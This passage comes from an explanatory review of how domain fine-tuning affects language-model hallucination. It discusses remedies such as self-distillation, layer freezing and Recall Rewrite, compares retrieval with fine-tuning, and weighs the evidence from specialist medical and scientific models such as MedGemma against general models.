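If learning new facts does the damage, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Besides attention layers, a language model has feed-forward layers, which earlier research linked to the storage of facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind of layer and froze the rest:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts right | Held-out known facts right |
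|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model little more than the format of the answers, which preserved its old facts. This effect is not unique to attention layers. When the researchers trained smaller parts of the network, the model generally forgot more old facts as it learned more new ones, regardless of which part they trained. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix to prevent it.

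Freezing therefore has much the same effect as early stopping, but it doesn't require finding the right moment to stop. It has the same drawback for the company, because the model doesn't learn the manual. The researchers did not test freezing on other kinds of factual questions, so its effect on OOD inputs is unknown.

### Staying close to an earlier copy

Self-distillation is meant to let the model learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the answer format. They saved a frozen copy, the "teacher", and continued training the original, the "student", on known and unknown facts together with this loss:

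L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = average over token positions of τ² × KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ))

L_task is the ordinary training loss. The z terms are the scores each copy gives to all possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how much the unlikely tokens count, and the value used here, 0.5, concentrates the comparison on the likely ones. The weight of the penalty, λ, is set to 1.

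KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives Italy 80% and Greece 20%. Ignoring temperature, the penalty is zero for a student that matches these probabilities, 0.19 for one that gives each country 50%, and 0.83 for one that reverses the two.

The two parts of the loss conflict on a new fact, because the teacher doesn't produce the answer the student is being trained to give. With λ at 1, the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts, versus 94.6% in standard training. Its accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 2 points from the peak, compared with 15 in standard training. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored about 85% on held-out facts after standard training and about 95% after self-distillation.

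The penalty protects old facts even though it applies only to the training questions. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the model represents the held-out subjects similarly to those in the training set, so keeping its outputs stable for the training subjects also keeps them stable for the held-out ones. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The penalty therefore seems to work by preserving the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

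Methods that limit changes to the weights did less well. The table gives each method at its best setting:

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights judged important) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
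| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A penalty on the size of weight changes treats equal-sized changes alike, even though some affect other answers far more. Gekhman and colleagues had updated all the weights, so the LoRA result is useful for the many companies that rely on LoRA. It reduced the damage by only about five points, so it is a partial remedy.

These experiments used clean lists of facts. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. They measured response quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the responses with reference answers. To measure how well the model retained facts, they used 229 factual questions that the base model had answered reliably.

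| Training | Preferred in AlpacaEval | Factual questions right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | 82.1% → 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% → 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 81.7% → 86.0% |

The base model's AlpacaEval score was about 39%, so all three methods made it a better assistant. Both remedies also kept its factual accuracy higher than standard training did, but standard training lost only about six correct answers. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the larger drop from standard training's peak accuracy of 86.9%, reached after three of the five passes. In this run, stopping standard training at that point would have preserved the facts at least as well as either remedy.

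The factual questions came from subjects in the Alpaca data, so they differed from the training examples mainly in form. Self-distillation is therefore promising, but it is untested on subjects far from the training data, where the company most wants to know its effect.

Dang and colleagues tested a remedy called KnownPatch, which finishes the training with known facts, and found that it also helped out of distribution, on the Wikidata questions. With 20% known facts, the model did slightly better on those questions than one trained entirely on known facts. Ending with even 5% known facts worked much better than mixing the same examples in random order. The benefit extended to types of fact that the final set didn't cover, so it didn't come only from practising the right kind of question. The company could try this cheaply by ending its training with general questions the model can already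 answer, as long as it checks that the model can still answer questions about the manual.

### Training on what the model already knows

Another approach changes the training answers so that the model only has to state things it already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using Qwen3 4B and 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

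Their most effective method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

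According to this test, the base model knew 79% of the factual claims. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table also includes three other methods. FLAME trains the model on answers the model itself generated. UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the model assigns low probability. Evidence Rewrite checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia and removes unsupported claims. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

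| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, largely because the model declined to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues report that FActScore rose from 34% to 76%, but their version of the score counts every abstention as fully correct. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all of the supported ones, which may be better for a company whose customers expect an answer.

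On a broader set of 500 subjects, half of them without a Wikipedia page, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% and the number of abstentions from 2 to 55. It also raised OLMo 3 7B's share of supported claims in biographies from 37% to 47%.

The researchers then used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to test whether the model abstained on the right ones. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

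| Type of unanswerable question | Original answers: abstained on unanswerable / answerable | Recall Rewrite: abstained on unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% / 12% | 64% / 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% / 12% | 66% / 27% |
| Real question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% / 24% | 79% / 47% |

Most of the change came from the model abstaining more often. Its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain rose by about three to four points on two of the three sets and fell by about two on the other. On the last set, the model declined nearly half of the questions it could have been expected to answer.

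General ability hardly declined, with the average score on four benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions falling from 69.8% to 68.9%. Part of the drop came from the model abstaining on 30 of the 541 instruction-following prompts. These were mostly requests for creative writing, where saying "I don't know" makes little sense.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training answers but kept the number of refusal examples at 302. The model abstained on 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were known, on 13 when half were known, and on 4 when none were. Training on unknown claims thus made the model much more likely to write about unfamiliar people, as the imitation argument predicts. The answers with only known claims were also somewhat longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6, but that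 seems unlikely to account for such a large difference.

The tests differed in form from the Open Assistant conversations, and UnknownBench contained invented concepts, so the results give some evidence about unfamiliar inputs. They don't show what happens when a company trains a model on one subject and customers ask about another.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does include such a test. The researchers had models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, then trained each model on its own text after removing doubtful claims. They identified these claims with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. Training on the filtered text worked better than training on Wikipedia text. It also usually worked better than training on the model's own text checked against Wikipedia, even though the checked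 text contained fewer errors. Unfamiliar true statements apparently did more harm than some familiar false ones.

The table shows the share of correct claims for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, when trained on one kind of text and tested on each of the three:

| Tested on | No further training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
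| Plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

Accuracy rose in every case, including the six in which the subject changed. The gains were less consistent for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4% after training on medical terms.

Much of the improvement probably comes from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10. When the researchers kept the same number of claims but chose them at random, accuracy on biographies still rose to 53.4%, about half the full gain. They didn't repeat this control across subjects, so we can't tell how much of the OOD improvement comes from selecting true claims more accurately. Abstentions also rose, with Mistral declining 44.5% of requests for biographies after training on plots.

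Neither approach helps a model learn anything new, since both remove or avoid facts it doesn't already know. If the company applied Recall Rewrite to its manual, it would delete most of what it wanted to teach the model.

### Supplying the facts with the question

The company could also leave the facts out of the weights and put them in the prompt. Even a few examples in the prompt can undo some of the damage from fine-tuning. When Gong and colleagues added worked examples with short explanations, the gap between Llama trained on known facts and Llama trained on unknown ones shrank from 12 points to 2. This suggests that most of the missing answers were still in the model. The result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. They also tested the examples only on the kinds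 of questions the models had trained on.

Examples can help a model retrieve what it has stored, but they don't supply facts it lacks, such as when the accounting program locks an idle session. Retrieval-augmented generation can supply them if the system finds the right page of the manual. It requires no fine-tuning, so it adds no new facts to the weights that could interfere with old ones. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents, but it moves the problem to the search component, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

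*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on events from 2024, which were too recent to be in the original training data of its three 7-billion-parameter models. It used more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. Each had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

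| Model | Base | With retrieval | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Training on the articles barely helped. Retrieval more than doubled the base models' accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning did better still. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which makes this result less surprising. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same descriptions of events, so the tuned models had already been trained on the material in the test. They were also trained to choose among four options and may have learned what correct options tend to look like. The retrieval systems had no such training.

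Yang and colleagues measured only accuracy on questions with four answer options, and their models couldn't abstain. The results therefore don't show how often either system would invent an answer when replying to the company's customers in its own words. Yang and colleagues also didn't test the fine-tuned models on subjects unrelated to the training data. A retrieval system that doesn't change the model's weights will answer such questions as the base model would, unless the search adds a misleading passage.

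## Specialist models in medicine and science compared with general models

The accounting company might prefer to buy a model that another firm has already tuned on accounting. Customers in medicine and science have had that choice for years, because many developers have trained general models further on journal articles, textbooks and exam questions. Comparing such a specialist model with the general model it started from shows the effect of the extra training. A comparison with the best general model on the market helps a customer choose, but it can't isolate that effect because the two models usually differ in other ways, such as size and age.

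### Seven scientific models and their starting points

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared seven scientific models with the general models they were built on. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each about one concept, with 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. The concepts come from highly cited survey articles or, for arts and humanities, from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on the concept from memory, then listed supporting references. They tested 18 models: the seven scientific models, nine open general models and two commercial systems, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, which can search the web.

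The researchers scored the paragraphs with OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore. It checked each claim against the article the concept came from and penalised paragraphs with too few claims. The researchers also looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and counted it as valid if they found a publication with nearly the same title. The citation score, which has the same form as VERISCORE, combines the share of a model's references that are valid with how close the number of valid references comes to a target of five.

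| General model → scientific model | Supported claims | Valid-citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
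| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

The score for supported claims fell by two to seven points in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. The citation score fell in all seven.

These effects are small compared with the variation from one prompt to the next. As a group, the general models differed from the scientific ones by 0.15 standard deviations in supported claims and 0.22 in citation scores. In the five pairs where supported claims fell, the difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. With 2,500 prompts per model, even differences this small are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could have causes other than the scientific content of the training.

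The size of the decline may depend on how the models were trained. SciLitLLM and S1-Base underwent continued pre-training on scientific documents, 170 million of them for S1-Base, before supervised fine-tuning. The four models in these two families had the largest falls in supported claims. OpenScholar and SciTulu had only supervised fine-tuning, and their scores fell less or not at all. This pattern is consistent with the evidence that learning many new facts disturbs stored ones, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues list forgetting among the possible causes. But the comparison covers only four model families, and their training differed in other ways too. For example, SciLitLLM's training included 3 million general instructions, so the difference between its results and Qwen2.5's may partly reflect different instruction tuning.

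The citation scores also depend on how many references a model gives, and all seven scientific models gave fewer than their general counterparts. SciTulu 70B averaged 2.1 per paragraph, compared with 5.1 for Tulu 2 70B. A model that gives two real references scores 0.57, less than the 0.60 scored by a model that gives five and invents two of them. SciTulu's lower score is therefore partly due to giving too few references rather than to hallucination.

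That explanation works less well for S1-Base 32B, which averaged 5.7 references. It gave none for 304 of the concepts, but even if those prompts scored zero, its average over the others would be only about 0.26, compared with 0.37 for Qwen3 32B. The automated check seems fairly reliable, since it correctly classified 90% of the 115 references that people checked by hand. However, it tests only whether a publication exists, and 10 of the 35 real publications in that sample were unrelated to the concept.

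### How far to trust the claim scores

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also ran VERISCORE, which checks claims against Google results, on three of the pairs. OpenScholar scored better than Llama 3.1, which they attribute to its retrieval system. That explanation is doubtful because the prompts included no outside documents and OpenScholar's citation score fell, which would be odd if the model were retrieving papers. It may have been running without its search component.

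The length of the answers offers a simpler explanation. VERISCORE gives lower scores to answers with too few supported claims, with a target of 19 in this study. If a model makes C claims per paragraph on average, one can estimate the share that were supported by working backwards from its score:

share supported ≈ score × (C + 19) / 2C

This is rough because it applies a formula for single answers to averages, but the results are remarkably even:

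| General model → scientific model | VERISCORE | Claims per paragraph | Estimated share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.594 → 0.549 | 17.1 → 14.4 | 63% → 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.604 → 0.629 | 17.8 → 19.2 | 62% → 63% |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.662 → 0.653 | 17.6 → 17.3 | 69% → 69% |

By these estimates, scientific training changed how much the models wrote but had little effect on the share of claims that were supported. By contrast, SciLitLLM 7B's OpenFActScore fell by more than five points.

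To find out which metric to believe, the researchers had people judge 958 claims written by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. Two annotators worked on each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. OpenFActScore agreed with them on 61% of the claims they considered worth checking. That sounds better than it is, because the annotators and the metric both accepted most claims and would have agreed on about 59% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

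kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.61 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.05

VERISCORE agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators only reached a kappa of 0.30 with each other, so VERISCORE did almost as well as a second person. But they had read the same search results that VERISCORE used, which probably raised its agreement with them. Those results also weren't always good evidence, since VERISCORE drew on Facebook more than any other website in arts and humanities.

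The kappa of 0.05 between OpenFActScore and the annotators seriously weakens the claim that scientific models make more false statements. If the annotators' judgments are correct, OpenFActScore accepts true claims only about five percentage points more often than false ones. A model that went from making only true claims to making only false ones would then lose about five points. Four of the scientific models lost more than that, so lower accuracy can't fully explain their drop in score.

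The estimate is rough, since the annotators often disagreed and OpenFActScore may work better on the scientific models than on the two models in the check. Still, much of the fall probably reflects something other than accuracy. For example, a scientific model might mention more details that are true but missing from the one article used to check them. Sonar's result also suggests this, since it had the lowest OpenFActScore of all 18 models even though it can search the web.

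I would therefore put more weight on the citation results than on the results for false claims. The scientific models were worse at supplying real references, but the evidence that they made more false claims is weak. Neither metric gives any real sign that scientific training reduced false claims, as a buyer would hope.

### Assertive wording and internal confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that scientific models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. They measured internal confidence by averaging the log probability the model gave to each token it wrote. They measured assertiveness with a program that rates the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6.

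The median rating for wording was 4.84 for general models and 4.87 for scientific ones. The median log probabilities were −0.125 and −0.154, or typical token probabilities of about 88% and 86%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. That would match Gao's description of a model that copies an expert's confidence but lacks the expert's information.

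The individual pairs give much less support to this idea:

| Scientific model, compared with its general counterpart | Internal confidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| S1-Base 8B | Lower | More assertive |
| SciTulu 7B | Lower | More assertive |
| OpenScholar 8B | Lower | No clear change |
| SciLitLLM 7B | Lower | Less assertive |
| SciLitLLM 14B | Higher | Less assertive |
| S1-Base 32B | Higher | More assertive |
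| SciTulu 70B | Higher | More assertive |

Only two of the seven models became both less confident internally and more assertive, while SciLitLLM 14B became more confident and less assertive. Internal confidence fell in all four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger ones, so size may affect it more than the scientific training does.

The choice of general models also exaggerates the average difference in confidence. The general group includes two Llama 2 chat models that were among the most confident, but none of the scientific models were built directly from them. The average log probabilities of the two groups differ by about 0.032 with those two models included, but by only about 0.013 when the general group is limited to the seven matched models.

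Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of a model's confidence in a fact. When a fact can be phrased in several equally good ways, the model gives each wording a low probability, even if its confidence in the fact is high. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated either measure as a test of overclaiming. Their finding that assertive wording did not correlate with any of the other scores may be more useful to readers, since a confident tone did not indicate whether the claims or references were good.

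### General and specialist models in medicine

The gap looks much larger in medicine. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

An earlier version of the paper took its tasks from Med-HALT, a benchmark that also has seven tasks. Three test reasoning, such as noticing that none of the offered answers is right or that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory for publications, such as giving an article's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical literature. Doctors don't need to memorise PubMed numbers, and a model's score on such a task probably depends heavily on its size and pre-training data.

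The models also differed in other ways. In that earlier version, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, AlphaCare and MedAlpaca, all based on Meta's LLaMA models. The general models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning matters on these tasks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced hallucinations in many models. The current version adds newer specialists, including Google's MedGemma, but still compares two groups of unrelated models.

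A gap of 25 points could therefore appear even if medical training helped every model that received it. Suppose an old general model gives hallucination-free answers 40% of the time and medical training raises this to 51%. A new general model that scores 77% would still be far ahead. The comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between these products, but it doesn't show that medical training causes hallucination.

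Matching the models by size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates, apparently the share of wrong answers, for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Starting point | All questions | US medical licensing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 55.7% | 74.2% |
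| PMC-LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | 57.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | (general model) | 20.8% | 29.4% |

Llama 3.1 was clearly the best, but it is also newer than the models the three specialists started from. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time because the licensing exam has four options per question. Either they had learned almost none of the answers or they couldn't handle the format of the test, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

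*Med-HEAL* (2026) tested models on hospital discharge notes. BioMistral, a biomedical specialist, had the lowest score of five models before any help, at 48.1%. When asked to criticise its own answers, it often produced unrelated biomedical facts, probably ones it had learned in fine-tuning. Its training wasn't the only reason for its poor results, because it can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time and long notes filled most of that space.

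### MedGemma and the model behind it

The most closely matched comparison in medicine favors the specialist model. Google developed MedGemma from Gemma 3, its open general model. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rate the answers to each open-ended medical question. The physicians rated 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's.

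The open-ended test had 130 questions, so these percentages correspond to 24 and 20 bad answers. The difference of four answers, or about 3 points, could easily be chance. Its 95% margin of error is about ±9 points, or probably somewhat less because both models answered the same questions.

Larger multiple-choice tests show a clearer benefit, though they measure accuracy and not how readily a model makes things up. The improvement depended on whether the training had included questions from the same source:

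| Test | Same source in training? | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | No | 11.6% | 14.2% |

MedGemma gained 5 to 12 points on the tests that resembled its training data and under 3 on MedXpertQA, which did not. MedXpertQA is also much harder, so difficulty may partly explain the smaller gain. But the benefit also shrank in the package experiments as tasks became less like the training examples.

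Sellergren and colleagues report only minor losses on general benchmarks, possibly because medical material made up only about 12% of the mixture during continued pre-training and the rest came from Gemma 3's original data. Zucchet and colleagues found that replaying earlier training data in this way reduces how much old knowledge a model ultimately loses.

MedGemma was also trained on a larger model's answers to medical questions, a method Schulman had expected to make small models hallucinate more. The physicians' ratings show no sign of this, possibly because the training used the larger model's token probabilities as well as its text. If the larger model was uncertain about an answer, MedGemma would have learned some of that uncertainty from the probabilities.

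The evidence from matched comparisons is therefore mixed. SciFactCheck found worse references and possibly worse claims after scientific training, while Google found its own medical model at least as accurate as the general one. The two studies differ in subject, tests and training methods, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they show that specialist training neither always increases hallucination nor always reduces it.

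### Recognising a false answer

Another group of studies tests whether specialist models can recognise hallucinations in text they did not write. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions with correct answers from PubMedQA and had Qwen2.5 14B write a plausible false answer to each. The tested models then labelled answers as hallucinated or not.

Pandit and colleagues measured how well models detect false medical answers, using F1, which combines precision (the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right) and recall (the share of false answers that the model catches). General models, excluding the much larger GPT-4o, averaged 0.533, and medical models averaged 0.522. When the models also received the relevant medical passage, the averages rose to 0.784 for general models and 0.660 for medical models. Pandit and colleagues conclude that general models are better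 at this task.

F1 is a poor guide here because a model can raise its score by labeling more answers hallucinated. The weakest models' precision of about 0.5 suggests that about half the answers are false, in which case a model that labels every answer hallucinated would get an F1 of about 0.67. When models weren't given the passage, only GPT-4o scored higher than that.

Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical and the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are the closest to a matched pair. Without the passage, the medical model scored 0.619 and the general one 0.522. The published precision figures imply that the medical model caught 59% of the false answers and the general one 39%, but the medical model also rejected about 31% of the true answers, compared with 10% for the general one. Both were right about 64% of the time, so the medical model rejected more answers but was no better at telling true from false.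 With the passage, the general model was right about 79% of the time and the medical one 74%.

Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". They report that medical models rarely chose this option, with BioMistral and OpenBioLLM choosing it less than 1% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B, a general model, chose it for 72% of the questions. But how often a model chose it seems to depend on the model family as much as on medical training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also a general model, chose it for only 2% of the questions, while its medical relative UltraMedical chose it for 30%.

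Sellergren and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which a specialist model had a much larger advantage. On MedHallu's hardest questions, MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.09. If these are F1 scores, MedGemma could have scored higher partly because it labelled more answers as hallucinated. Being able to detect false answers also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid writing them.

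Pandit and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 and 2024 for the opposite view, that fine-tuned models hallucinate less when they write. Judging by their titles, the papers cover whether a model's internal state reveals a lie, how well models express uncertainty, and how to detect hallucinations with fine-tuned models. None of them compares specialist models in medicine or science with general models, so they seem to be indirect support at best.

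### Training a model to reject false premises

More direct evidence that fine-tuning can help comes from models that interpret medical images. In *MedHallTune*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training set with more than 100,000 images and about a million question-and-answer pairs. Roughly half of the questions contain something false, such as a tumor that isn't in the image, a wrong description of an organ, or a mistaken medical claim, and the target answer corrects the error. For example, if the user asks whether the image shows a ruptured heart wall, the model should reply that there is no visible evidence of one. The other half are ordinary questions, included so that the model doesn't learn to reject everything.

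Yan and colleagues report that training on this set reduced hallucinations in several models, both medical and general. The trained models also did better on sets of medical image questions they hadn't trained on. This encouraging result matches what Kang and colleagues found with text, that a model can learn to respond better to difficult questions if the training answers show it how.

But the main test is similar to the training data. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for both, and it also supplied the reference scores for marking. It was told to write ordinary questions that could be answered "yes" where possible, so a model could learn which style of question usually contains a mistake without looking at the image more carefully. Medical students and physicians checked the 2,238 test questions, which should have removed wrong answers but not clues in the wording. The improvement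 on other question sets is better evidence because those sets may not contain the same clues.

MedHallTune also differs from ordinary domain training because it is meant to teach a model to correct false premises. A company that trains a model on a manual gives it only questions that have answers. To get the same benefit, the accounting company could add questions about menus and commands that don't exist, with answers that correct the mistake. It would have to test the model on false premises written by other people, preferably real customers.

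### Choosing between a specialist and a larger general model

A specialist model that beats the model it started from may still be worse than other available models. On the text questions in MedXpertQA, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 25.7%, while OpenAI's o3, a general model from 2025, scored 54.6%. The gap was much smaller on MedQA, where MedGemma scored 86.2% and o3 scored 93.3%, but MedGemma had been trained on questions from the same source.

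How specialist models compare with general ones also depends on the type of task. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of tests on psychiatric cases, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It did particularly well at classifying specific disorders and answering multiple-choice questions. On open-ended tasks, such as planning how to manage a patient's treatment, it scored 82% to 88%, compared with about 96% for the best general models. These scores measure the quality of the answers and don't show how often either kind of model made things up.

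Small specialist models still have practical advantages. Sellergren and colleagues point out that a hospital can run MedGemma on its own computers, keep the same version for years and adapt it further. They also estimate that the most expensive model in their comparison costs 500 times as much to run as MedGemma 4B. These advantages don't make MedGemma's answers more accurate, but they may determine which models a hospital can use.

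The accounting company has less to gain from a ready-made specialist model. A model tuned on accounting might be more accurate about depreciation or sales tax, but its developer would not have had the company's manual to train it on.
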